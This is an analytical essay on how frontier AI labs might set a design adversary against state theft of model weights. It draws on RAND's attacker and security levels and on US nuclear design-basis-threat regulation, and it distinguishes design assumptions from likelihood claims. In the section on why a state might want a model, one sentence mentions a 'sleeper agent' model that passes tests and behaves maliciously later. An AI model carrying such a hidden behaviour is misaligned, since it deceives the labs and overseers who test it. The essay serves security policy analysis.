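# Designing AI Lab Security Against the Strongest Attacker, and Telling the Public How Likely That Attacker Is

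## Assumed attackers, likely attackers and inflated threats

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, have to decide which attackers their security should keep out, as security engineers do for every system they protect. The attacker they choose, described by what it can do, is called the design adversary, and they build and test the protection to withstand it. A bank might choose a gang of robbers. Nuclear regulators write down one for a whole class of plants and call it a design basis threat. For AI labs, a far stronger candidate is a powerful state that wants a copy of the model. People disagree about whether labs should build for such an attacker and what anyone should tell the public about it.

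A lab's head of security might say, "We design for a state that spends years and a billion dollars to steal our model." This describes a design decision, and whether the decision is sound depends on what the protection costs and what would happen if the model were stolen. A listener may well conclude that a state is stealing the model, which is a factual claim that the statement doesn't make.

Suppose an intelligence service has the people and money to steal from an AI lab but is using them to spy on another country's submarines, and no other state is trying to steal from the lab either. The claim that a state is attempting theft would then be false, but the claim that the lab should design its security against a state may still be sound, because the lab has to be ready if the service changes its priorities. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*,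 a study of how to protect the research know-how behind AI models, warn that building and accrediting facilities for the strictest level of protection can take years.

The billion-dollar design can also be a waste when the threat is real, for example if a state has bribed a lab employee but the only model in the building is one that anybody can download. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it.

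### Capability, vulnerability, attempt, likelihood

Discussions of state attackers tend to conflate capability, vulnerability, attempt and likelihood. Capability is what an attacker could do, given its staff, money, tools and legal powers. Vulnerability is what a target could not stop, and it depends on the attacker, since a lock that stops a hobbyist may not stop an intelligence service. Attempt is whether anyone tries to attack. Likelihood is the probability of a successful attack within a given period, and it is of little use to a planner if the period isn't stated.

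Capability, vulnerability and attempted attacks each require different evidence. A state's past actions against other targets are evidence of its capability. A lab can learn about its vulnerability by hiring people to break in. Neither shows whether anyone is trying to attack the lab. That evidence must come from intrusion logs, intelligence or an arrest.

The arithmetic is simple if an attacker makes at most one attempt a year:

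P(theft in the year) = P(attempt in the year) × P(success, given an attempt)

Capability and vulnerability together fix the last factor, and they say little about the one before it. Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Lab A would lose its model nine times in ten if a state tried, but the yearly chance that a state tries is 1%. Its yearly risk is 0.9%. Lab B would beat off nine attempts in ten and faces one every year, so its yearly risk is 10%. Lab B is much the better defended of the two and about eleven times as likely to lose its model. Repeated attempts also add up. If each has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (Real attempts are not independent, because a lab that catches one may close the hole, and an easy target probably attracts more of them.)

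RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible various methods of attack were for various attackers. It explained that a score roughly represents the chance that a single operation could carry out the method in the real world against an average technology company with only basic protection, and that the chance of at least one success is higher where many attempts are likely. The scores reflect whether an attacker would accept the costs and risks of a method, but only for an attacker that already wants the model and needs that method to get it. A 5 for the strongest states is therefore a conditional claim about what would happen if they tried. Turning it into a likelihood claim requires an estimate of the chance of an attempt, which the scores do not include.

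### Why engineers assume a strong attacker

The practice of assuming a strong enemy is older than computers. In 1883, when armies wanted to secure the telegraph, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography with six requirements for a cipher system. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy could steal it "without causing trouble" (translated in Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). All the security should rest on the key, a small secret that the users can replace.

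In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Cryptographers quote it as "the enemy knows the system" and call it Shannon's maxim. Shannon's first reason for the assumption was that it made the mathematics tractable. He expected the objection that it was unrealistic, since a codebreaker often does not know which system the sender used. He replied first that the assumption is weaker than it looks. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, the type can be treated as part of the unknown key, and the theory still applies. He also replied that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because anyone who uses a system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

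For part of the theory Shannon went much further and gave the enemy unlimited time and manpower. No such enemy has ever existed, but the assumption was useful because it led to an exact result. Perfect secrecy, in which the enemy learns nothing about a message's contents by intercepting it, is possible, but it requires at least as many possible keys as there are possible messages. Nobody reads the paper as a forecast that such an enemy will appear.

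Both rules are for testing a design. An engineer who assumes the enemy has the blueprint learns which protections still hold, and those protections don't depend on which real enemy has it. Outsiders can also review a design that does not need secrecy, and *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) points to the long record of open analysis exposing weaknesses that the original designers had missed. RAND applies similar reasoning to AI labs. From the middle of its scale upwards, a defender must assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because one of them works at the lab, knows of a software flaw that the vendor has not found, or has studied the system for longer than its developers did.

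I think this applies only partly to a state with a billion dollars, because there are two definite differences.

Kerckhoffs's rule is easy to follow, since the designer gives up little more than the comfort of secrecy, while defending against a top state can change how a whole company works. Shannon's remark about the long run is based on the fact that secrets tend to get out with use, but no comparable fact guarantees that a top-priority state operation will eventually reach a given lab. The maxim is a good reason to assume the attacker knows the system, but assuming it has a thousand staff has to be justified on other grounds, mainly the consequences of a theft.

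### What the attacker would take

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. These figures date from 2024, but the gap between them shows why someone would steal the weights. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the layout of the network, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring and, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, without having invested in any research.

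Stealing a model's weights means copying them, so the lab still has its file. The trade publication SecurityWeek noted in 2024 that a skilled intruder could copy the weights without altering the original, and the owner might never know. Even an owner who does know cannot recall the copy or switch it off. A company can change a stolen password, and Kerckhoffs wanted keys to be easy to change for this reason. A lab can train a successor to a stolen model, but that does not stop the stolen one from working as well as it did on the day of the theft.

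By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had "irreversibly leaked". It cited press reports about language models from Meta and the French company Mistral. These cases show that a lab cannot undo a leak, but they are not evidence of state attacks, and RAND does not present them as such.

To compare attackers of different strengths, RAND sorted operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and gave each a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The resources in the table are rough upper limits for a single operation.

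| | Attacker category (OC) | Resources for one operation | System at the matching security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Can likely thwart OC1 |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Can likely thwart most of OC2 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Can likely thwart OC3 |
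| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million, state resources | Can likely thwart most of OC4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure built over decades | Could plausibly claim to thwart most of OC5 |

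RAND's claim is weaker in the bottom row, where it says only that SL5 can plausibly be claimed to protect against most OC5 operations, the work of top-tier state attackers. The categories also grade operations regardless of who runs them. A state that sends ten people after a lab for a few months is running something close to OC3, so news that "state hackers" have broken in somewhere does not by itself mean that they ran an OC5 operation. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, across all targets worldwide.

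Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the scale from weights to know-how, describe it as a tool for answering the "conditional question" of what an organisation would have to do to protect something against an attacker of a given strength, if it wanted to. They leave others to judge whether it should want to. The top level has also become a specification that developers can build to, with the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026.

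### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a threat to the public as greater or more certain than the available evidence supports. A speaker can do this without lying. Cautious planning is not threat inflation, even when its assumptions are gloomy, because preparing for an attack is different from telling the public to expect one.

*Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on American foreign policy from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, illustrates how honest people can inflate a threat. In its example, someone warns a beginner skiing the gentle slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches and tells true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, but doesn't mention that an avalanche in New Hampshire is a remote possibility. The statement "A state could copy this model and the lab could not stop it" can mislead in the same way. It may be correct, but it doesn't tell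 the listener how likely a state is to try.

The definition needs a standard of evidence because "greater" has to mean greater than something. Without one, a critic who calls a warning inflated is saying only that they are less worried. Hindsight can't be the standard, because a well-founded warning of a one-in-ten chance isn't inflated if the attack doesn't come, as it usually won't, and a warning with no evidence behind it is inflated even if an attack happens to follow. The essay collection *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* measures inflation against what a disinterested analysis would justify, though its introduction notes that many scholars find the definition imperfect.

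*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), which examines the American government's case for invading Iraq, defines threat inflation more specifically. It counts any claim beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible. It also counts three patterns: worst-case assertions on one unrelated question after another, a double standard that favours alarming intelligence, and circular argument. In the Iraq debate, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

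The test of expert opinion is the hardest to apply to AI labs. The experts whom RAND consulted agreed much less about what the strongest attackers could do than about the weaker ones, so the range of plausible claims is widest for the attackers the argument is about. Many of the people who know most also work for the labs or sell them security, and the Cato Institute chapter concedes that prudent warning is hard to tell from inflation when warning is the speaker's job. Double standards and circular arguments are easier to check for because a reader can often find them in the speaker's own words.

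The dispute over AI labs and state attackers involves two independent questions: how labs should design their security, and what the public should be told. On design, some hold that frontier labs should design their security against the most capable states, including OC5. Others would match the assumed attacker to the risk that a particular model poses, and strengthen the defence as that risk grows. On public warning, some want to warn people about state attackers now, before an irreversible theft. Others hold that anyone who tells the public that such an attack is likely, or already under way, needs evidence for that claim beyond the reasons for designing against it.

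## What a nuclear design basis threat assumes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, wrote its first design basis threat (DBT) in 1977. It did so on its own initiative, according to *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009), an appeals court ruling on a later version. The first DBT assumed a modest enemy, saboteurs with hand-held weapons and perhaps some inside information. The regulations now contain one DBT for radiological sabotage, meaning damage to a plant that could expose the public to radiation, and another for theft of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. The NRC requires plants to defend against the sabotage DBT "with high assurance". Fuel factories that handle weapons-usable material must defend against both.

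### From intelligence reports to mock attacks

The process begins with intelligence. According to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, the agency's staff keep in regular contact with the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. Every twelve months they review the threat for the NRC's commissioners to establish whether the DBTs are still a sound basis for designing protection. The agency calls the sabotage DBT a "reasonable hypothetical threat". The staff base this attacker on evidence about real groups, but they don't claim that any such group is about to attack.

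The NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, a final rule issued in 2007, explains how the agency's staff arrived at the number of attackers but doesn't disclose the number. The staff looked at the size of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years and compared the results with earlier analyses to find long-term trends. They kept the few very large attacks in the data. They also studied the small number of known attacks on guarded facilities, and terrorists' own manuals for armed assaults. This kind of analysis can show how many people tend to take part when a group attacks, but not how often a group will attack a nuclear plant, and the DBT contains no yearly probability of an attack.

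The staff choose the enemy's tactics from those that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies then comment on the draft, and the commissioners decide.

The design basis threat has a public part and a secret part. The public part is a general description in the federal regulations, at 10 CFR 73.1. Since 2007 it has described attackers who can split into teams and come from several directions, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to destroy. They may have active help from an insider. They may arrive by land or water, set off a vehicle bomb to support an armed assault, or attack the plant's computers. The secret part is a set of restricted "adversary characteristics documents", which give the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bomb. The NRC can update these documents as the threat changes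 without rewriting the regulation, as long as the new details fit its wording.

Each plant then designs its own defence of guards, barriers and training, and the NRC reviews the plan. Finally, a mock enemy force tries to get in and simulate the destruction of a "target set", a group of components important to safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 briefing for the US Congress, the NRC ran 23 of these inspections in 2012. Eleven found deficiencies, most of them minor, and in one exercise the attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set. The NRC requires plants to add protection promptly when an exercise exposes a weakness.

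### Why the DBT is not a worst case

Some commenters on the draft of the 2007 rule complained that it did not cover every conceivable attack, such as a bomb dropped into a pool of spent fuel or a large explosive launched from a boat. The NRC replied that it did not intend the DBTs to represent "worst case" scenarios, because there is no limit to the attacks that people can conceive. Shannon could assume a codebreaker with unlimited time and manpower because he only wanted to prove a theorem, whereas the NRC has to limit the attacker it assumes because companies hire guards based on that assumption.

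A drawback of relying on the attackers' record is that the DBT tends to grow after an attack. The NRC added vehicle bombs in 1994, the year after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in New York and an intruder got into a nuclear plant. It strengthened the DBT again in April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and gave the industry 18 months to comply fully, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Including tactics that groups have only discussed or practised gives some earlier warning, but the data will not include a new idea that a group has kept to itself.

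The NRC based the DBT on evidence about attackers, but also limited it to the largest adversary that it believed a private security force could reasonably repel. It did so mainly because the law generally restricts plant guards to weapons that civilians may own. Congress allowed the NRC in 2005 to authorise better ones, but the most powerful remain with the military and the police. The NRC thought it unreasonable to require a company to defeat an enemy that only those weapons could stop.

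The DBT is therefore not a measure of how strong the real threat is. If terrorists became much stronger but private guards could do no more than before, the DBT might not change. The NRC also allowed for raising the DBT if better-equipped guards made that reasonable.

### Attacks that the plant leaves to the government

About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft rule asked the NRC to consider shielding reactors against aircraft. The most popular proposal was "beamhenge", a ring of steel beams and cables that would break up an airliner before it reached the buildings. The NRC declined and left air attack out of the DBT. It wrote that it was not "discounting the airborne threat", but that stopping an aircraft was the job of other federal organisations.

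The NRC gave practical reasons. Actively defending against an airliner takes military weapons such as anti-aircraft missiles. A private company would have very little time to confirm that an aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire, and might cause damage in the surrounding community. The NRC therefore left prevention to the military and the aviation authorities, through measures such as air patrols, reinforced cockpit doors and passenger screening, and made the plants responsible for limiting the damage if prevention failed. In 2002 it had ordered plants to plan for large fires and explosions. It reported that its own engineering studies of a few plants confirmed a low likelihood that a crash would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NRC has since 2009 required designers of new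 reactors to show that after an airliner crash the core would stay cooled or the containment building would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would remain safe.

The treatment of aircraft shows why no design adversary should be read as a forecast. The NRC can include an attack in the DBT without expecting it, or leave out one that it considers plausible.

In 1967, amid concern that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted 10 CFR 50.13, now called the "enemy of the state" rule. Under the rule, a plant's owner does not have to provide design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protecting against attacks, including sabotage, by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". Opponents challenged the rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* and lost in 1968. The judges accepted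 the Commission's argument that it was not practicable to design a reactor against the full range of modern weapons, and that the nation as a whole shares the risk of enemy attack. The rule was still in force in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The NRC wrote that the DBT "does not focus on the identity, sponsorship, or nationality of the adversaries" but on what they can do. A plant must therefore defend against a handful of gunmen whom its guards can reasonably repel, even if a foreign government sent them. The nuclear industry had argued for something close to an exemption for attackers sent by foreign governments, saying that a larger DBT would conflict with the 1967 rule, but the NRC disagreed. RAND similarly categorizes attackers on AI labs by what they can do.

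The table shows how the NRC had divided the work by 2009.

| Attack | In the DBT? | Who has to stop it | What the plant has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed teams, by land or water | Yes | The plant's guards | Keep a force and a plan that can defeat them |
| Vehicle bomb, by land or water | Yes | The plant | Defend against it, including in support of an armed assault |
| Cyber attack within the DBT | Yes | The plant | Protect its computers |
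| Hijacked airliner | No | The military and aviation authorities | Limit the damage; new reactors must also meet design requirements |
| Attack of a kind only a foreign military could carry out | No | National defence | No design measures specifically for it |

Some commenters wanted a clear line between the company's job and the government's, but the NRC answered that such a line was neither possible nor desirable. It expected guards to also resist an enemy stronger than the design basis threat, with declining effectiveness, while police and federal forces responded with whatever resources they had.

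### Nineteen attackers, and the question of cost

The critics' most concrete demand concerned the number of attackers. Several commenters thought that a plant should be able to defeat at least 19, the number of men who carried out the attacks of September 2001. Others asked for protection against up to two dozen, in several teams. The NRC replied that the September 2001 attacks were not a single assault by 19 people, because the US government's official terrorism report for 2001 had described "four separate but coordinated aircraft hijackings". It acknowledged that the FBI had counted them as one act of terrorism by four coordinated teams, and said that these views were only one part of its statistical analysis.

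Counting the September 11 attacks as four hijackings rather than one attack gives a force of about five attackers instead of nineteen. In a conference presentation, *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, Kuperman and Kirkham (2013) estimated that the NRC assumes about five or six outsiders, with one or two insiders. Their estimate fits the four-hijackings reading but doesn't confirm it, because the real figure is secret. Their slides also list sea attacks as excluded, which seems to conflict with the 2007 rule's provisions for boats and waterborne bombs.

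Treating the hijackings as separate attacks is defensible if the aim is to find the typical size of a team that attacks one building. It is a weaker answer to the critics, who argued that an organisation had shown it could recruit and coordinate 19 people for a suicide attack and might send that many to one place next time. Past group sizes are weak evidence of what such an organisation would choose to do against a well-guarded target.

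Critics also suspected that the NRC had let cost determine the design basis threat. They argued that "what a private force can reasonably be expected to repel" was another way of saying "what the owner can afford". A 1987 court decision bars the NRC from considering cost when it decides what counts as "adequate protection" of the public. It may weigh costs against benefits only for safety measures beyond adequate protection, as it did for the vehicle barriers of 1994. The NRC denied the critics' claim and said it had relied on threat assessments, its experience and the legal limits on guards. It accepted that cost could play a part in the detailed guidance, where it chooses between different ways of meeting a requirement.

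The denial is more convincing for some parts of the DBT than for others. The law keeps anti-aircraft missiles out of private hands, whatever a company is willing to spend. But no comparable law stops a company from hiring another fifty guards, so someone has to judge how big a force is reasonable, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considering expense. The commissioners themselves disagreed about the right level. In January 2009, according to news reports that the Congressional Research Service cites, they split 2–2 on a staff proposal to give the enemy additional capabilities in the secret part of the DBT, and the proposal failed.

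### One threat for every catastrophic site

Kuperman and Kirkham object to making the assumed enemy depend on who owns the building. Terrorists who want a catastrophe have no reason to bring fewer people just because a utility company owns the target. Kuperman and Kirkham estimate that the DBT of the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons complex, assumes about 20 attackers. These attackers may carry rocket-propelled grenades and heavy sniper rifles, which the NRC leaves out, though the department assumes a weaker enemy at its reactors. The assumed enemy also varies between military sites, at the local commander's discretion.

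They allow that a lower DBT for some high-value sites would make sense in any of four circumstances:

- the government has reliable intelligence about which sites terrorists will attack;
- it is confident that they would send smaller forces against certain sites;
- it can reliably predict how the consequences of different attacks compare;
- it provides backup protection that makes up for what private owners don't have to do.

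They believe none of these holds. They call the backup "illusory" because a police assault team would take an hour and a half to arrive, and attackers could set off a meltdown in minutes. They propose a single DBT for every American nuclear facility, public or private, that poses a catastrophic risk. Where the law or an owner's finances limit what private guards can do, the NRC could split the DBT into a smaller threat for the owner to defeat and a larger one for government forces.

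Kuperman and Kirkham's proposal keeps the NRC's division of labour but changes the government's share, which covers attacks beyond the design basis threat. Under the 2007 rule, government agencies are expected to respond to such attacks, while the proposal would require government forces to be able to defeat a specified enemy.

The NRC had addressed a related idea in 2007, when commenters wanted federal forces to take over plant security. It answered that it had no power to order this and did not think it wise, because soldiers or federal guards would create a second chain of command inside a plant whose staff also have to keep the reactor safe during an attack. This concern weighs against putting soldiers among the plant's employees, but less against a dedicated government unit nearby, which would still meet Kuperman and Kirkham's objection about time.

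Kuperman and Kirkham also consider doing without a design basis threat (DBT). A game-theoretic approach would spread defences so that every possible attack offers the attacker the same expected payoff, which depends on the attack's chance of success, its consequences and how much the attacker values those consequences. In principle this wastes less money than preparing every site for one fixed enemy. But all three quantities are hard to know, especially the last. The method would also mean leaving a site undefended against an enemy judged able to destroy it but unwilling to. Kuperman and Kirkham think no government would accept that, and they suspect that a DBT may be more efficient after all. This is a good practical argument for a design adversary, because the planner can define one without first knowing what the attacker wants.

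### Public Citizen v. NRC

The public rulemaking of 2005 to 2007 was partly the result of a lawsuit. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian group concerned with nuclear safety, sued because the NRC had revised the DBT without a public procedure. They dropped the case when the agency agreed to hold one. They disliked the resulting rule, and in May 2007 they asked the Ninth Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states, to review it. New York State also challenged the rule, and California supported them. Their main complaint was that the rule excluded air attacks.

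The court ruled against them in July 2009. Judge Hall, writing for the majority, found that the NRC had long considered both whether a threat was credible and whether private guards could reasonably fight it, even if it had never stated this in one place. Hall reasoned that an airliner is more like a missile than a truck, because guards can't engage the crew after impact and can't lawfully have the weapons to stop it before. The court found "no basis in the record" for the accusation about cost, since a limit on the size of a guard force might reflect the practical difficulty of maintaining a private "standing army". Hall added that the NRC could lawfully have considered cost in this case, because it had found that other agencies and the plants' damage-control measures already gave adequate protection against aircraft.

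Judge Thomas agreed that the private-guard standard was lawful but dissented on aircraft. Thomas wrote that nobody disputed that terrorists might credibly use an airliner against a plant, and that the studies in the public record warned that some plants might not survive it. The NRC relied on its own unpublished studies, which reached the opposite conclusion, and did not even mention the public ones. Thomas also thought it inconsistent for the NRC to require passive barriers against truck bombs but dismiss them against aircraft merely because guards can't shoot aircraft down.

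The majority answered that the NRC had added the truck barriers as an extra precaution and was not obliged to repeat it. That may settle the legal point, but it leaves open whether a steel shield would be worth building. The judges could overturn the rule only if the NRC had been arbitrary or had broken the law, and they did not decide whether the attacker it assumed was strong enough.

### The international definition

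The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, uses a broader definition. In its 2011 recommendations on physical protection, a DBT consists of the attributes and characteristics of adversaries, inside or outside a facility, who "might attempt" theft or sabotage and against whom the operator's protection is designed and tested. Like the NRC's version, this definition doesn't require an estimate of how probable an attempt is. It also doesn't limit the adversary to what private guards can handle, so that limit is an American policy choice and not part of the concept. Each state decides how strong the adversary in its DBT should be.

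Some countries can't afford to defend against the maximum credible threat from a non-state group. Kuperman and Kirkham describe a proposal for three tiers, in which a country would defend against that threat, the greatest threat it could afford to defend against, or a minimum set by an international body. They object that nuclear terrorism has global consequences, so a poor country's weak defence would endanger other countries too, and that publishing the tiers would show attackers which targets are easiest.

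### The same enemy with fewer requirements

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, including its security rules, to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks".

The commissioners changed the mock attacks first, approving a plan in April 2026 under which the NRC will stop leading the exercises by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant owners will run them while NRC staff observe. The agency will still choose the target, but it will stop using the labels "effective" and "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that owners know their plants best and can make the exercises more realistic, and that both sides learn more when nobody is trying to win. The worry is that a company will help plan the test of its own defences, and that the public will lose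 a simple statement of the result.

In June the agency proposed a much larger revision. Under the NRC's *modernizing security requirements* (2026), plants would still have to protect against the DBT of radiological sabotage in 10 CFR 73.1, but they would have more freedom in how they do it. The proposal would:

- remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant;
- let a plant rely on the police or other outside forces, with the Commission's prior approval if it relies on them alone;
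- replace the aim of preventing serious core damage and spent fuel sabotage with that of keeping any release of radiation below set doses;
- exempt a reactor from most of the physical security rule if its design leaves the DBT attackers nothing they could destroy to cause a larger release, even with no guards or operators stepping in;
- change "high assurance" to "reasonable assurance", which the Commission has treated as equivalent since 2016.

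The agency estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of it for the industry. The NRC (2026) presented the proposal in its press release as a way to focus on real-world risks and accommodate new reactor designs without weakening protection. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, said the proposal was clearly meant to save reactor owners money. Lyman warned in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the new dose limits would allow attacks to cause a worse radioactive release than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. He also argued that local police have other priorities and too little training to replace a plant's own security force. UCS welcomed stronger protection against theft of some of the more highly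 enriched fuels that new reactors use.

The proposal was not yet final in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a rule on licensing data was the first major change to reactor regulations the NRC had completed under the president's order.

If the proposal passes, two plants could face the same assumed attackers with very different defences, one with a large guard force on site and the other relying on the police to arrive. The public can learn little about a plant's security from a description of the attackers unless somebody also runs a demanding test of whether its defences would stop them.

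### What AI labs can take from the nuclear case

Nuclear regulation is a good precedent for choosing a design adversary and writing it down. A lab that has specified its attacker can decide which defences it needs, hire people to play the attacker, and find out where it fails. It can do this without forecasting an attack, as the NRC has done for decades. The precedent also supports applying the requirement selectively. The NRC requires power plants to defend against a common adversary, but it exempts research reactors from the DBT because most hold limited amounts of material that is hard to disperse.

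The nuclear case gives much less support to the idea that a private company should defeat a foreign state by itself. Kuperman and Kirkham estimate that even the Department of Energy assumes an attacking force of about 20 people, compared with 1,000 in RAND's strongest category of attacker. Supporters of security level SL5, who want labs to build for that attacker, can't just cite nuclear plants as a precedent.

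The NRC's reasons for limiting what private owners must defend against apply only partly to AI labs. Its legal argument was that private guards can't have military weapons. A lab can isolate a network, vet its staff and restrict who can copy a file without such weapons, so the law limits its defences less, although the lab may still be unable to match a state's skill and patience. The NRC could also rely on a plant to fight the fire and keep the core cool if the government failed to stop an aircraft. A lab can do very little after its weights are stolen, so if it relies on the government to handle the strongest states, the government has to stop them before they reach the weights.

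Kuperman and Kirkham's split design basis threat is probably the most useful part of the nuclear debate for AI labs. A lab could describe one attacker it commits to stopping alone and a stronger one it can stop only with government help, and name the agency that has agreed to help. If no agency has agreed, the lab knows that nobody is defending the model against the stronger attacker.

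## The case for designing AI labs against the strongest states

If no agency is ready to defend a lab's models against the strongest states, the lab can accept the gap or start closing it. Supporters of security level SL5 want frontier labs to start now. They argue that the models are extremely valuable, that nobody can reverse a theft, that attackers pick the weakest way in, and that a strong defence takes years to build. Their premises don't include a prediction that a state will attack.

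### Why a state might want the model

Frontier model weights now represent billions of dollars of research and development, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations. Many people also expect the weights to give countries a geopolitical advantage.

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 on how labs could reach SL5. The main example in its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an even more valuable target, a lab close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, because each model could help build a better one. Other states would have strong reasons to steal the model or to stop a rival from having it.

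A state whose own developers had nearly caught up would have a less obvious reason to steal a model. Thiergart (2025), one of the Task Force's two leaders, said in the talk *Security* that such a state would still have a reason to sabotage its rival. If two countries are level when AI research starts to speed itself up, a delay of weeks might decide which one stays ahead. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* mentions one possible method, a "sleeper agent" model that appears harmless in tests and behaves maliciously later.

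The argument from irreversibility applies less strongly to sabotage than to theft. A lab that finds its model has been damaged can restore an earlier copy and lose only time, though Thiergart thinks the lost time could be decisive. A lab can't undo the theft of its weights, so it must improve its security before the first theft.

### One way in is enough

RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights and sorted them into nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as attacking outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before the lab buys it, and reading the faint signals that computers give off. RAND warns that methods from different categories can be independent paths to the weights, so extra spending against one doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, guarding a server well does little to protect the weights if there is a second copy on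 a less secure machine.

Some invented numbers show how much the weakest path matters. Suppose an attacker tries one method from each category. The lab stops eight of them 99% of the time but the ninth only half the time. If the attempts are independent:

P(at least one works) = 1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.5 ≈ 54%

Making the eight good defences perfect would lower this only to 50%. Bringing the ninth up to 99% would lower it to about 9%.

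The attacker a lab designs against determines which attack paths it tries to close. A lab that plans for criminal hackers may never ask whether a foreign intelligence service has sent one of its job applicants. Many methods also cost states less than a defender might think. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to find or buy. A state that has already acquired such a flaw for other operations pays far less to use it again, although each use risks exposing it.

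A lab's research ideas may be easier to steal than its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most important ideas are small enough to leak in a casual conversation. A thief would still need computing power, data and engineers to use such an idea, so it is not a full substitute for the model. But if a lab protects only its weights against a top-tier state attacker, that attacker can still gain by stealing its ideas.

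### How RAND scored the attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, 6 government national security staff who specialised in information security, 6 experts from the security industry, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and 2 specialists in insider threats. The company staff may have had an interest in the results, but it is hard to say in which direction, since their employers would gain from better protection but also have to pay for it.

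RAND searched for real cases of each attack method and included the method if somebody had used it successfully. It also included some newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each attacker category. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue with each other. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of expert opinion because some answers were ranges or comments that it couldn't average. It ignored claims that a method was infeasible for a category if attackers in that category had already used it.

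In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table shows a selection of the scores.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an employee | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
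| Using a large stock of software flaws unknown to the vendors | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking in with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Taking over the site with military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Top-priority state operations (OC5) score 5 on 20 of the 38 methods, compared with nine for standard state operations (OC4) and two for criminal groups and insiders (OC3).

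These are the chances that one operation would succeed against a company with basic protection, assuming someone attempts it. For methods that defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed that the company had that defence.

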